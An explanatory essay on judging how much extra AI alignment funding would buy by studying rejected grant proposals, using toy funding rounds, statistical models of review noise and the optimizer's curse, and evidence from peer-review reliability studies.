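# What rejected proposals reveal about the value of more alignment funding

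## What can a rejected proposal say about the value of more money?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and how to keep them under human control as they grow more capable. AI companies do some of this research and pay for it themselves. Much of the rest depends on grants, and funders turn down most of the proposals they receive. The quality of those rejected proposals matters a great deal in estimating how much alignment research another million dollars, or another billion, would buy.

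The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. AI safety is a broader field than alignment, and funders seldom report the two separately. Other funders give much less. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, at about $60 million for 2025, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, at about $3 million a year with one full-time member of staff.

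Governments and AI companies also fund alignment research, sometimes together. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from other governments, charities and firms. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Some company schemes are much smaller. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's own service.

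Much more funding may be coming. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees will also have money to give, though most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach alignment research.

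### From application to decision

AISI describes its application procedure in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). Suppose a university group wants £400,000, which is within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million. The group first submits an expression of interest with up to 500 words on the problem and the plan, up to 500 on deliverables, up to 200 on the budget, and a list of the team's five most relevant earlier outputs. AISI checks that the group is eligible, then assesses whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, novel and likely to produce something others can act on, and whether the team can deliver it.

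If the group makes the shortlist, a research sponsor works with it for four weeks on a full proposal. A panel independent of the sponsor assesses the proposal, and each funder in the coalition may score it again by its own criteria before the final decision. The timetable for the round that opened in July 2025 allowed one week to sift the expressions of interest and three to five weeks to judge the full proposals.

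AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It rejected some 700 applicants based on about 1,200 words each, and another 41 after a month of coaching. Those 41 are the most relevant to what a larger budget would have bought. They could not count on reapplying the next year, because although AISI had planned another round for summer 2026, its *The Alignment Project* page later described a similar programme that year as unlikely.

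Smaller funders have simpler procedures. At the LTFF, one fund manager leads the review of each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Colleagues may add their own scores, and the fund pays if the average clears a threshold. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026 for donors to fund projects jointly, has no common threshold. Paid evaluators recommend projects, each donor decides which evaluators to follow, and donors who want the same project split its cost.

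### A round of five proposals

An invented funding round is the easiest way to learn the terms. A funder has $300,000, and five groups ask for $100,000 each. Reviewers estimate each project's value in arbitrary units.

| Proposal | Assessed value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Fund |
| B | 8 | Fund |
| C | 6 | Fund |
| D | 5 | Reject |
| E | 1 | Reject |

The *funding bar* is the lowest assessed quality, or value per dollar, that the funder will accept, which here is 6. D is a *near miss*, a proposal rejected just below the bar. The *marginal grant* is the grant that a small change in the budget would add or remove. The funder would add D if it had $100,000 more and drop C if it had $100,000 less.

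A, B and C are worth 24 units together, so the average return is 8 units per $100,000. The *marginal return*, the value that the next dollar produces, is lower. The next $100,000 buys D, which is worth 5 units, and the $100,000 after that buys E, which is worth 1.

A donor who judges the fund by its past work will notice the 8 but not the 5. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), by Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, warns that donors may assume their gift pays for a charity's average work, or even its best. The bar for funding also changes over time. The LTFF's threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5, but by August 2023 the fund had raised it to 2.9 because applications had become better and more numerous while donations had fallen.

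The toy funder has a fixed pot, and real ones often don't. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced roughly $40 million in grants, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. In a call like that the funder sets the bar first and the spending follows from it. This changes what a refusal means. In the toy round D failed because the money ran out at C. In an open-ended call D would have failed because the funder thought it a poor use of $100,000, with the $100,000 still in the bank. (Even then money is in the background, since a funder with a finite endowment presumably sets its bar by what the same dollars could buy later. A much richer funder would set it lower.)

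### The inference and its mirror image

The argument from rejected proposals to the value of more money runs like this:

1. Near misses resemble the work that funders pay for.
2. With more money, funders would pay for the near misses too.
3. The near misses would then produce about as much value as the funded work does.
4. So the field is *money-limited*: proposals worth funding go unfunded for want of money.

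*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, reports that a recent grant round, Lightspeed Grants, had drawn far more applications of basic promise than it could pay for, and that the LTFF was also short of money for grants it wanted to make. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and said he was passing on word of mouth.

A weak version of premise 1 is almost always true. In a ranking of 800 proposals, the 61st will look much like the 60th, whatever the state of the field. For the argument to work, the resemblance must last as far down the list as the new money would reach. If AISI's budget had grown by 5%, only the next three proposals would have needed to be good, but tripling it would have meant relying on proposals down to the 180th, which did not make the shortlist. The resemblance is also to the weakest funded work rather than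 the typical grant, so premise 3 can only support a value close to that of C in the toy round, not the average of A, B and C.

Premise 2 holds when the funder's budget is fixed. But if the funder already has spare money, new donations will reach the proposals it narrowly rejected only if they lead it to lower its bar.

Suppose premise 1 is false, and quality drops sharply just below the bar. Extra money could then fund only proposals that reviewers had good reason to reject. Those would produce little, so a sensible funder would keep the money. Such a field is *people-limited*, meaning it has money but too few capable people or good projects to spend it on. Wentworth thought alignment had been in this state for the few years before 2023, with grantmakers able to fund everything they found promising and still have money left over. In a people-limited field, the best use of a marginal dollar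 is probably to train or recruit researchers. Wentworth expected such grants to make much less sense once money was short.

### When nobody has time to say yes

Both arguments assume that the funder's staff can properly evaluate every project worth considering. If they can't, the field may be *evaluator-limited*, meaning that it has money and good projects but too few people to find, judge and shape those projects.

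Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, states this view most plainly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Muehlhauser estimated that a new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, and wrote that without that hire the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". *We're building grantmaking AI public funding infrastructure* also ranks grantmaker capacity above money as the field's biggest bottleneck. Both claims should be discounted somewhat, since Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and the other piece promotes a platform for training grantmakers. But the idea predates both pieces, as a commenter on Wentworth's 2023 post reported that Open Philanthropy staff had said at a conference that they lacked the qualified people to hand out money fast enough.

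The writer Scott Alexander questioned this under Muehlhauser's post. If Coefficient had money to spare, he asked, why could one name five well-known organisations that could each absorb another $10 million? Muehlhauser replied with four reasons why a good group might still have a gap in its budget. The group may want money from other funders so as not to depend on Coefficient. Its extra spending may do some good, but too little to meet Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to examine every new request. Or the group may still be waiting in the queue. Only the last two reasons involve staff time. Spending that falls below the bar is an ordinary near miss, and would go unfunded however many grantmakers Coefficient hired. So an unfunded good project is weak evidence of any particular shortage until somebody finds out why it is unfunded.

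How grantmakers spend their time also limits what rejections can show. *What's wrong with grantmaking* separates passive grantmaking, in which the funder evaluates the proposals that arrive, from active grantmaking, in which the funder chooses a gap, finds a founder and helps to shape the plan. Active work takes far more staff time per dollar. Muehlhauser's colleagues had moved towards it because critical gaps had drawn no good applications, and they closed an open call to free up time for it. A closed call produces no rejections, and the work a funder most regrets not funding may never have been proposed.

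Each shortage should leave its own pattern among the refusals.

| Shortage | Best rejected proposals | Money after the round | Usual reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Close to funded work, a long way down the list | None | Others ranked higher |
| People | Much weaker than funded work | Left over | Not worth funding |
| Evaluators | Some good, few examined closely | Left over | No time to investigate, or too little known about the applicant |

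No single column is enough to identify the shortage. Unspent money could reflect a shortage of people or evaluators, while unfunded good work could reflect a shortage of evaluators or money. One way to tell these apart would be to give a sample of the rejected proposals to fresh reviewers with plenty of time. If they overturned many of the rejections in a field with money to spare, the shortage would be of evaluators. If they mostly agreed that the work was poor, that would suggest a shortage of people, though not conclusively, because applications could also be weak if the best projects would exist only once a grantmaker went out and created them.

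### Why an acceptance rate settles nothing

Funders publish their acceptance rates more readily than any other figure, but a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that good work is going unfunded. In an invented example, two pools each hold 100 proposals, all at the same cost, and a funder can afford ten from each. The deep pool has 40 proposals worth 9 units each and 60 worth nothing. The shallow pool has 10 worth 9 units each and 90 worth 1. If the funder picks the best proposals, both pools have a 10% acceptance rate and an average return of 9 units per grant. Doubling the budget would add 90 units from the deep pool but only 10 from the shallow one.

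The acceptance rate also depends on how easy it is to apply. Adding a hundred hopeless applications to the deep pool would lower its acceptance rate to 5% without changing what the next dollar buys. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding (Open Philanthropy, 2025). It asked for only 300 words at first and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether their project fitted. This is a reasonable way to find unfamiliar researchers, but it will lower the acceptance rate.

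Real acceptance rates are no better a guide to the value of more money. The Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of its applicants. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that a separate AISI programme, on the resilience of society to AI, made 20 grants from over 300 applications. The LTFF had the highest rate of the three, funding 263 of 878 applications (30%) in the year to March 2023, yet a few months later it told donors that it was short of money.

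Inferring the value of more money from near misses is uncertain for several reasons, whatever the acceptance rate. Reviewers may be unable to rank proposals reliably near the bar; Lightcone Commons warns donors that few dependable signs separate good grants from bad ones. High scores may not lead to good research. A near miss may have *counterfactual funding*, money it would get elsewhere if this funder refused, so funding it would add less than it seems to. The *applicant pool*, everyone who applies to a given round, leaves out capable people who might apply if the budget were larger. The same few overworked evaluators might also have to allocate that larger budget.

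## How is a marginal return worked out from a ranked list of proposals?

Proposals A to E all cost $100,000, so ranking them by value also ranked them by value per dollar. Real proposals differ widely in cost, and a funder who wants the most from a fixed budget should rank them by value per dollar. Here is another invented round, in which we assume for now that the reviewers' estimates are correct.

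| Proposal | Value | Cost | Value per $100,000 | Running total of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 | $100,000 | 9 | $100,000 |
| G | 16 | $200,000 | 8 | $300,000 |
| H | 18 | $300,000 | 6 | $600,000 |
| I | 5 | $100,000 | 5 | $700,000 |
| J | 12 | $400,000 | 3 | $1,100,000 |
| K | 2 | $200,000 | 1 | $1,300,000 |

With $600,000, the funder pays for F, G and H and gets 43 units. A reader can find the marginal return by looking up the budget in the last column and reading across. The last $100,000 went into H and bought 6 units, and the next $100,000 would pay for I, which would add 5. A further $400,000 would pay for J, at 3 units per $100,000. A ranking by total value would have put J third. Its top three proposals, H, G and J, cost $900,000 and produce 46 units, while F, G, H and I produce 48 for $700,000.

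The table can be graphed as a descending staircase, with cumulative cost on the horizontal axis and value per dollar on the vertical axis. The area under the stairs up to the budget is the total value bought, and their height at the budget is the marginal return. Economists usually plot the inverse, a supply curve that shows the price of each further unit of value, which is about $11,000 from F, $17,000 from H and $100,000 from K. With hundreds of proposals, the steps approximate a smooth curve. The marginal return then equals the funding bar, if the funder ranks by value per dollar and spends the whole budget.

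In the model, each proposal's value is the same whichever others are funded. In practice, two teams on the same problem may duplicate each other's work, and a new dataset is worth more if someone else has the money to use it. The model also leaves out the cost of the staff who rank the proposals.

### How steeply the curve falls

The marginal return falls slowly as funding grows if many proposals lie just below the bar. If the proposals within one unit below the bar ask for $2 million in total, spread evenly, an extra $1 million lowers the bar by half a unit. If they ask for only $200,000, the same $1 million funds all of them and leaves $800,000 for proposals more than one unit below the original bar.

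Most pools probably have few proposals near the top in quality and many near the middle. If quality follows a bell curve, a pool of 1,000 proposals has about 18 in a band a tenth of a standard deviation wide around the cutoff for the top 100, and about 40 in a band of the same width around the median. Expanding funding from the top tenth of the pool to the top fifth therefore lowers the cutoff by 0.44 standard deviations, while expanding it again to the top three-tenths lowers the cutoff by only another 0.32.

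The marginal return also depends on how unequal the proposals are in value. A drop of 0.44 standard deviations is trivial if the best project is worth twice the typical one, but serious if it is worth a hundred times as much.

### Adding review noise

Funders don't observe quality, of course. They observe scores. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, model a score as the pool's average plus the proposal's true quality, the assessor's tendency to mark high or low, and a leftover error. For present purposes the last two can be lumped together as noise. *Review reliability*, written R below, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between proposals:

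R = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

A high score is partly merit and partly luck, and only the merit carries over into the research. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the best guess at a proposal's quality is the pool's average plus R times the distance of its score from that average. If R is 0.4, a proposal that scores 8 in a pool averaging 5 has an expected quality of 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.2. This pull toward the average is called regression to the mean. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same relation for a program that picks the best-scoring of several changes to itself. It identifies the relation with the breeder's equation, which farmers use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

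The algebra is easier with quality and scores both standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The multiplier then becomes the square root of R:

expected quality = √R × score

The square root appears because noise makes the scores more spread out than the underlying quality. The standard deviation of quality is √R times that of the raw scores, so a quality gap that is R times the score gap in raw points is √R times the score gap when each is measured in its own standard deviations.

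### Funding the top tenth

Suppose a funder can afford the top tenth of a large pool of equally expensive proposals. If the quality of the proposals follows a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With perfect review, the funded tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the next tenth, which a doubled budget would add, averages 1.045. If review has a reliability of 0.4, an illustrative value, multiplying both averages by √0.4 (about 0.63) gives 1.11 and 0.66.

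The gap between the groups has narrowed from 0.71 to 0.45, but both groups have got worse, so this is not necessarily good news for anyone who wants to fund the near misses. With reliability at 0.4, the funder funds only about 41% of the proposals that truly belong in the best tenth. Another 21% score in the next tenth, and the remaining 38% score lower.

Zero on this scale is the average proposal, which might itself be worthless or very valuable. So although 1.045 is 60% of 1.755, we can't conclude that the next tenth is worth 60% as much as the funded one. To get from quality to value, we need an assumption about how the two are related.

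### When a few projects are worth most of the total

Research is often thought to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects account for most of the value. A simple way to model this is value = exp(1.5 × quality), with quality measured in standard deviations from the median. A median proposal is then worth 1 unit, a proposal one standard deviation better is worth 4.5, and a proposal two standard deviations better is worth 20. The best tenth of the pool holds 59% of its total value. These figures depend heavily on the 1.5, which is an assumption.

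To find the average value of a tenth of the pool, take every score in that tenth, work out the expected value of a proposal with that score, and average. For the tenth with scores between *a* and *b*, this is

V = 10 × ∫ₐᵇ exp(1.5√R·s + 1.125(1 − R)) φ(s) ds

where *s* is the score, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and the factor of 10 turns a tenth of the pool into an average. The second term in the exponent allows for surprises. Reviewers who are unsure of a proposal's quality may be wrong in either direction, but with an exponential the good surprises add more than the bad ones take away. The integral has an exact solution:

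V = 10 × exp(1.125) × [Φ(b − 1.5√R) − Φ(a − 1.5√R)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. The funded tenth runs from *a* = 1.28 to infinity and the next tenth from 0.84 to 1.28.

| Review | Average value, funded tenth | Average value, next tenth | Next as a share of funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 18.1 | 4.9 | 27% |
| Reliability 0.4 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 47% |

The next tenth is worth slightly more under noisy review than under perfect review, because it contains some excellent projects that reviewers misjudged. But most of the rise from 27% to 47% comes from the funded tenth losing over a third of its value. If a donor hears that a fund's near misses are about half as good as its grants, the reason could equally be that the fund receives many strong proposals or that it reviews them poorly.

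The percentage alone is not enough to tell these apart, because the ratio between the two tenths depends only on the product 1.5√R. A perfectly reviewed pool with a multiplier of 0.95 instead of 1.5 would also give 47%. Under perfect review, a multiplier of 0.5 gives 69% and a multiplier of 2 gives 15%.

### Why near misses resemble funded work in almost any field

If the heavy-tailed pool with perfect review contains 1,000 proposals, the 101st is worth about 1% less than the 100th. The proposals just above and just below the funding bar are therefore nearly equal in value, even though the second hundred proposals are worth barely a quarter as much as the first hundred.

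The marginal return at different budgets is more informative:

| Share of pool funded | Marginal return, perfect review | Marginal return, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The two columns are almost the same at the original budget and differ only further down, so a funder who looks only at the borderline would miss this.

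The shallow pool from the discussion of acceptance rates had a sharp drop in value, with ten proposals worth 9 units each, 90 worth 1, and money for ten grants. Suppose the good proposals score two points higher on average, and the scores include normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The ten funded proposals will then include about six of the good ones, and the next ten will include about two. The tenth and eleventh proposals will both have an expected value of about 3.5 units. This pool is clearly people-limited, since it contains only ten good projects and the funder can afford all of them, yet its near misses look as valuable as its marginal grants.

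Almost any smooth distribution of quality will make proposals just above and just below the bar nearly equal, and so will almost any noisy review. Near-equality therefore can't tell us whether money or people are in short supply. The same example suggests why it can't rule out a shortage of evaluators either. Under noisy review, the first ten grants produce about 59 units, and doubling the budget would add about 26. Perfect review would add 31 without any extra grants.

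A donor needs to know both how fast value falls over the range the new money would cover and what the same money would do elsewhere. Suppose the best alternative, such as training researchers or waiting for next year's proposals, yields 3 units for the price of one grant. In the heavy-tailed pool, a funder with perfect review should stop after funding the top 23%, and one whose review has a reliability of 0.4 should continue to about 33%. If the alternative yielded 10 units, both would already be spending too much if they funded the top 10%, no matter how well their near misses compared with their weakest grants.

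### The optimizer's curse

All this requires estimates of value, and a funder's scores will tend to be too high for the proposals it picks, even if no reviewer is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is right on average.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through the simplest case. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. In general, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate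 is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero.

Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

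In the top-tenth example with reliability at 0.4, the funded tenth scores 1.755 above the average, in standard deviations of the raw scores, but its true advantage is 0.70 in the same units. The next tenth scores 1.045 above the average, with a true advantage of 0.42. The raw scores therefore exaggerate both the quality of the funded work and its lead over the near misses.

The funder may still have chosen well. As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the mistake is in the forecast of how much value the choices will bring. Smith and Winkler correct for this by pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation before choosing, much as regression to the mean lowered the 8 to 6.2. If every score is equally reliable, this changes the forecast but not the ranking.

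Shrinking scores toward the average can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose a newcomer's proposal scores 8 with a reliability of 0.4, and a well-known group's scores 7 with a reliability of 0.8, in a pool averaging 5. The adjusted scores are 6.2 and 6.6, so the well-known group moves ahead. Businesses routinely make this kind of adjustment. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used on product experiments at Meta that gives each experiment its own correction. In grantmaking, a sound statistical correction will tend to push unfamiliar applicants below the funding bar, and some of the best near misses may be there only because nobody knew enough about them.

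The remedy also needs a reasonable prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that some of the overestimate remains if the chooser believes true values are more spread out than they are. This is a difficulty in a young field, where funders have little history to show how widely the value of projects varies. To avoid this difficulty, the same piece suggests choosing with one set of estimates and forecasting with another, independent set. A funder could do this by sending both funded and rejected proposals to reviewers who had no part in the decision. The second scores should be lower for both groups, with a larger fall for the funded proposals, so a fall in the near misses' scores would not by itself show that they were poor.

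### Why the average grant does not reveal the bar

Using the achievements of funded projects instead of proposal scores raises a difficulty that is well known from research on discrimination. The economist Gary Becker proposed what is now called the outcome test. If a bank's loans to minority borrowers are repaid more often than its loans to white borrowers, the bank is presumably holding minorities to a higher standard.

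Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use police searches of cars to explain why this inference can fail. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell which chance each driver has. If officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers, although both groups face the same threshold. This problem, called *inframarginality*, arises because the success rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, most of whom may be nowhere near it.

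In grantmaking, proposals take the place of the drivers and grants take the place of the searches. Suppose two funders each support any proposal with at least a 10% chance of success. The first receives proposals with a 1% or 75% chance, and the second receives proposals with a 1% or 50% chance. A donor comparing track records would prefer the first funder, but extra money would go to 1% projects at either. If only the second funder also received some proposals with a 9% chance, its bar and success rate would stay the same, but the return on its next dollar would be nine times as high.

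Knowing the acceptance rate as well doesn't solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which officers search 71% of red drivers, with 39% of searches succeeding, and 64% of blue drivers, with 44% succeeding. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, but they fit 30% and 25% equally well. Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimate the thresholds and the distributions of risk together, using 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments. Alignment funders have made far fewer decisions, and it is harder to tell whether a grant succeeded than whether a search found drugs.

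### Outcomes for funded work only

Funders also can't see what the rejected projects would have produced with the same money, which matters most here. Their records show only what became of the projects they paid for. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave this problem its name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them.

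D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company could test a stricter lending rule on its own records, because it knew which of its borrowers had defaulted. It couldn't test a looser rule, because the additional people that rule would have accepted had never had a loan. A funder with more money has the same problem, because it never funded the additional proposals it could now accept. Without further assumptions, it can only calculate bounds, by supposing first that all the extra grants would fail and then that all would succeed. In a heavy-tailed field, the upper bound is so high that the bounds are close to useless.

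Selective labels can also make reviewers look worse than they are. With reliability at 0.4, the correlation between score and quality is 0.63 across the whole pool. It falls to about 0.32 among the funded top tenth, because those proposals have fairly similar scores. A weak correlation among a funder's grants therefore doesn't show that scores hardly matter, or that the rejected proposals were probably as good as the funded ones. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) makes the same objection to most research on whether review scores predict results, because that research covers only funded work.

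Differences between decision-makers can sometimes make up for the missing outcomes. Some judges release more defendants than others, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use the lenient judges' cases to see what happens when people whom strict judges would have detained are released. The same method might work for a fund that sends each application to one of several managers, as long as the assignment is close to random and some managers are clearly more generous than others.

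Wang instead studies work that goes ahead despite rejection. A paper rejected by a conference is already written and can be published elsewhere. Wang collected 10,625 papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024, ranked each year's papers by average review score, and counted their citations over the next two years. A group of the top-ranked rejected papers, equal in size to 1% of the accepted papers, placed 10.69 percentile points higher in citations than a random draw from the rejected papers would. For a group ten times as large, the advantage was still 6.63 points.

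The average score was also a better guide to which papers to add than a single reviewer's enthusiasm. Some funders use a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer push through a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. At the largest budget, papers Wang picked for having one unusually keen reviewer did no better than papers picked by lottery, and 7.75 points worse than papers picked by average score.

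These results suggest that scores still contain information below the bar and that quality declines fairly gently there, at least at first. They are weaker evidence that value also declines gently. Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and a finished paper gives reviewers more to judge than a proposal does. More importantly, percentiles understate differences at the top. A paper with 300 citations and one with 10,000 may be a single percentile point apart, so the average percentile could fall gently while the chance of finding something exceptional falls steeply.

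## How reliably do reviewers rank proposals near the funding bar?

The most direct way to measure review reliability is to send the same proposals to a second set of reviewers. Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon did this in a 1981 paper in *Science*. They took 150 recent proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which the NSF had funded, and sent each one to about four new reviewers. The new scores would have reversed a quarter of the NSF's decisions, compared with half for a coin toss. They concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on which reviewers are assigned to it.

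Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this made review sound more like a lottery than it was. A "reversal" was any proposal that landed in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. The two sets of average scores correlated at between 0.60 and 0.66, depending on the field, and Harnad argued that counting reversals adds no information beyond those correlations. Indeed, if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 will put about 28% of proposals in different halves, slightly more than the study found. Harnad also objected that NSF officers read the reviewers' comments as well as their scores, and that they chose from the full pool of proposals rather than a sample in which half had been funded.

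The correlations are the more useful result. If two sets of reviewers make independent errors, their average scores should correlate at R, the reliability of each average. So the average score of about four NSF reviewers had a reliability of a little over 0.6, somewhat higher than the 0.4 in the top-tenth example.

Resampling the scores a funder already has is a cheap substitute for an expensive second review. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) used 2,705 proposals that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council considered in 2009. A panel of seven to 13 members had scored each proposal, and the council had funded 620. To imitate a slightly different panel, they drew scores at random from the real panel's scores, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking. They did this many times and counted how often each proposal ranked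 above the funding line.

| Actual decision | Always above the line | Sometimes above | Never above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded (620) | 255 | 365 | 0 |
| Rejected (2,085) | 0 | 423 | 1,662 |

Most of the funded proposals could have lost out with a slightly different panel. But 80% of the rejected ones would still have missed the funding line, so the panels were unsure only about a band of proposals around it. That band was wide and included 423 rejected proposals. If all the grants had cost the same, funding those proposals would have taken another two-thirds of the budget.

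"Sometimes" includes proposals that crossed the line in only a few resamples, so the 423 weren't all as good as the funded work. But the members of a panel had all heard the same discussion, and Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their resampled ones did. Consistency also varied a lot between disciplines. In the least consistent panel, only one proposal was always above the line, and another ranked anywhere from fifth to last.

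### How many reviewers an application needs

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, draws on 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65.

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how averaging helps. If one review has reliability R₁, the average of *n* independent reviews has reliability

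Rₙ = nR₁ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)R₁)

With R₁ at 0.25, the average score of two reviewers has a reliability of 0.4. Four reviewers raise it to 0.57 and nine to 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders would need between eight and 14 reviewers per application to reach that threshold. At that rate, the 800 applications to AISI's Alignment Project would need at least 6,400 reviews. Reliability is well below 0.75 at a fund where one manager's score largely decides the outcome, unless its managers are much more consistent than the Norwegian reviewers.

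There are also no obvious ways to make each review more reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would have reduced disagreement by only 1.5%, because most of it came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. More thorough reviews had 6% less disagreement.

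In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, the sociologist Cole argued that low reliability comes from disagreement among scientists about work at the research frontier, which occurs in every discipline, rather than from peer review itself. If that's right, alignment funders should probably expect less agreement than the figures above, because their field is young and its researchers still dispute which problems matter. However, the Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, and in a small field they may have learned from the same people and share the same blind spots. Such reviewers would agree with each other more often without being right more often, and adding more of them wouldn't help much.

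### When every proposal is strong

All these reliability figures depend partly on how much the proposals differ in quality. When proposals are similar, measured reliability falls even if reviewers are just as careful, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*. Two of the Norwegian funders illustrate this. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam typically scored an application within 0.54 points of its average on a seven-point scale, compared with a full point for the Kavli Trust's reviewers. Yet a single review was less reliable at Dam (0.18) than at Kavli (0.26), because reliability compares the differences between applications with the differences between reviewers, and Dam's scores had only half the spread of Kavli's. Kavli had just 12 reviewers, so its figures are less certain.

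The best-known study in this literature is *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). It recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, with 43 reviewers scoring 25 real applications. The estimated reliability of a single score was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, an article from the team's university, each reviewer scored consistently, but reviewers differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses into a score.

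The NIH had funded all 25 applications, some after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee replied in *When zero may not be zero* (2021) that a sample like this will often produce a reliability estimate of zero even when reviewers agree reasonably well across the whole pool. In 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, they found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. For 72 applications to another biomedical programme, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. The NIH estimate fell to exactly zero once they had dropped the worst-scoring applications, a little over 30% of the pool.

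That demonstration somewhat overstates the effect because Erosheva and colleagues chose the best applications by their average scores and then measured reviewer agreement using those same scores, which narrows the differences between applications twice. If quality and noise follow bell curves, new reviewers scoring the top 69% of that NIH pool should still have a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.26.

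The same assumptions give a rough test of whether range restriction can explain why Pier and colleagues estimated reliability at zero. Their applications came from roughly the top 18% of the NIH pool. If the original review had picked the true best 18%, a new reviewer's reliability within that group would be about 0.10. If it had relied on an average of three scores, it would have let in some weaker applications, and reliability would be about 0.21. The confidence interval around Pier and colleagues' estimate includes 0.10 but not 0.21. So range restriction probably explains most of the drop from 0.34 to zero, and may explain the rest.

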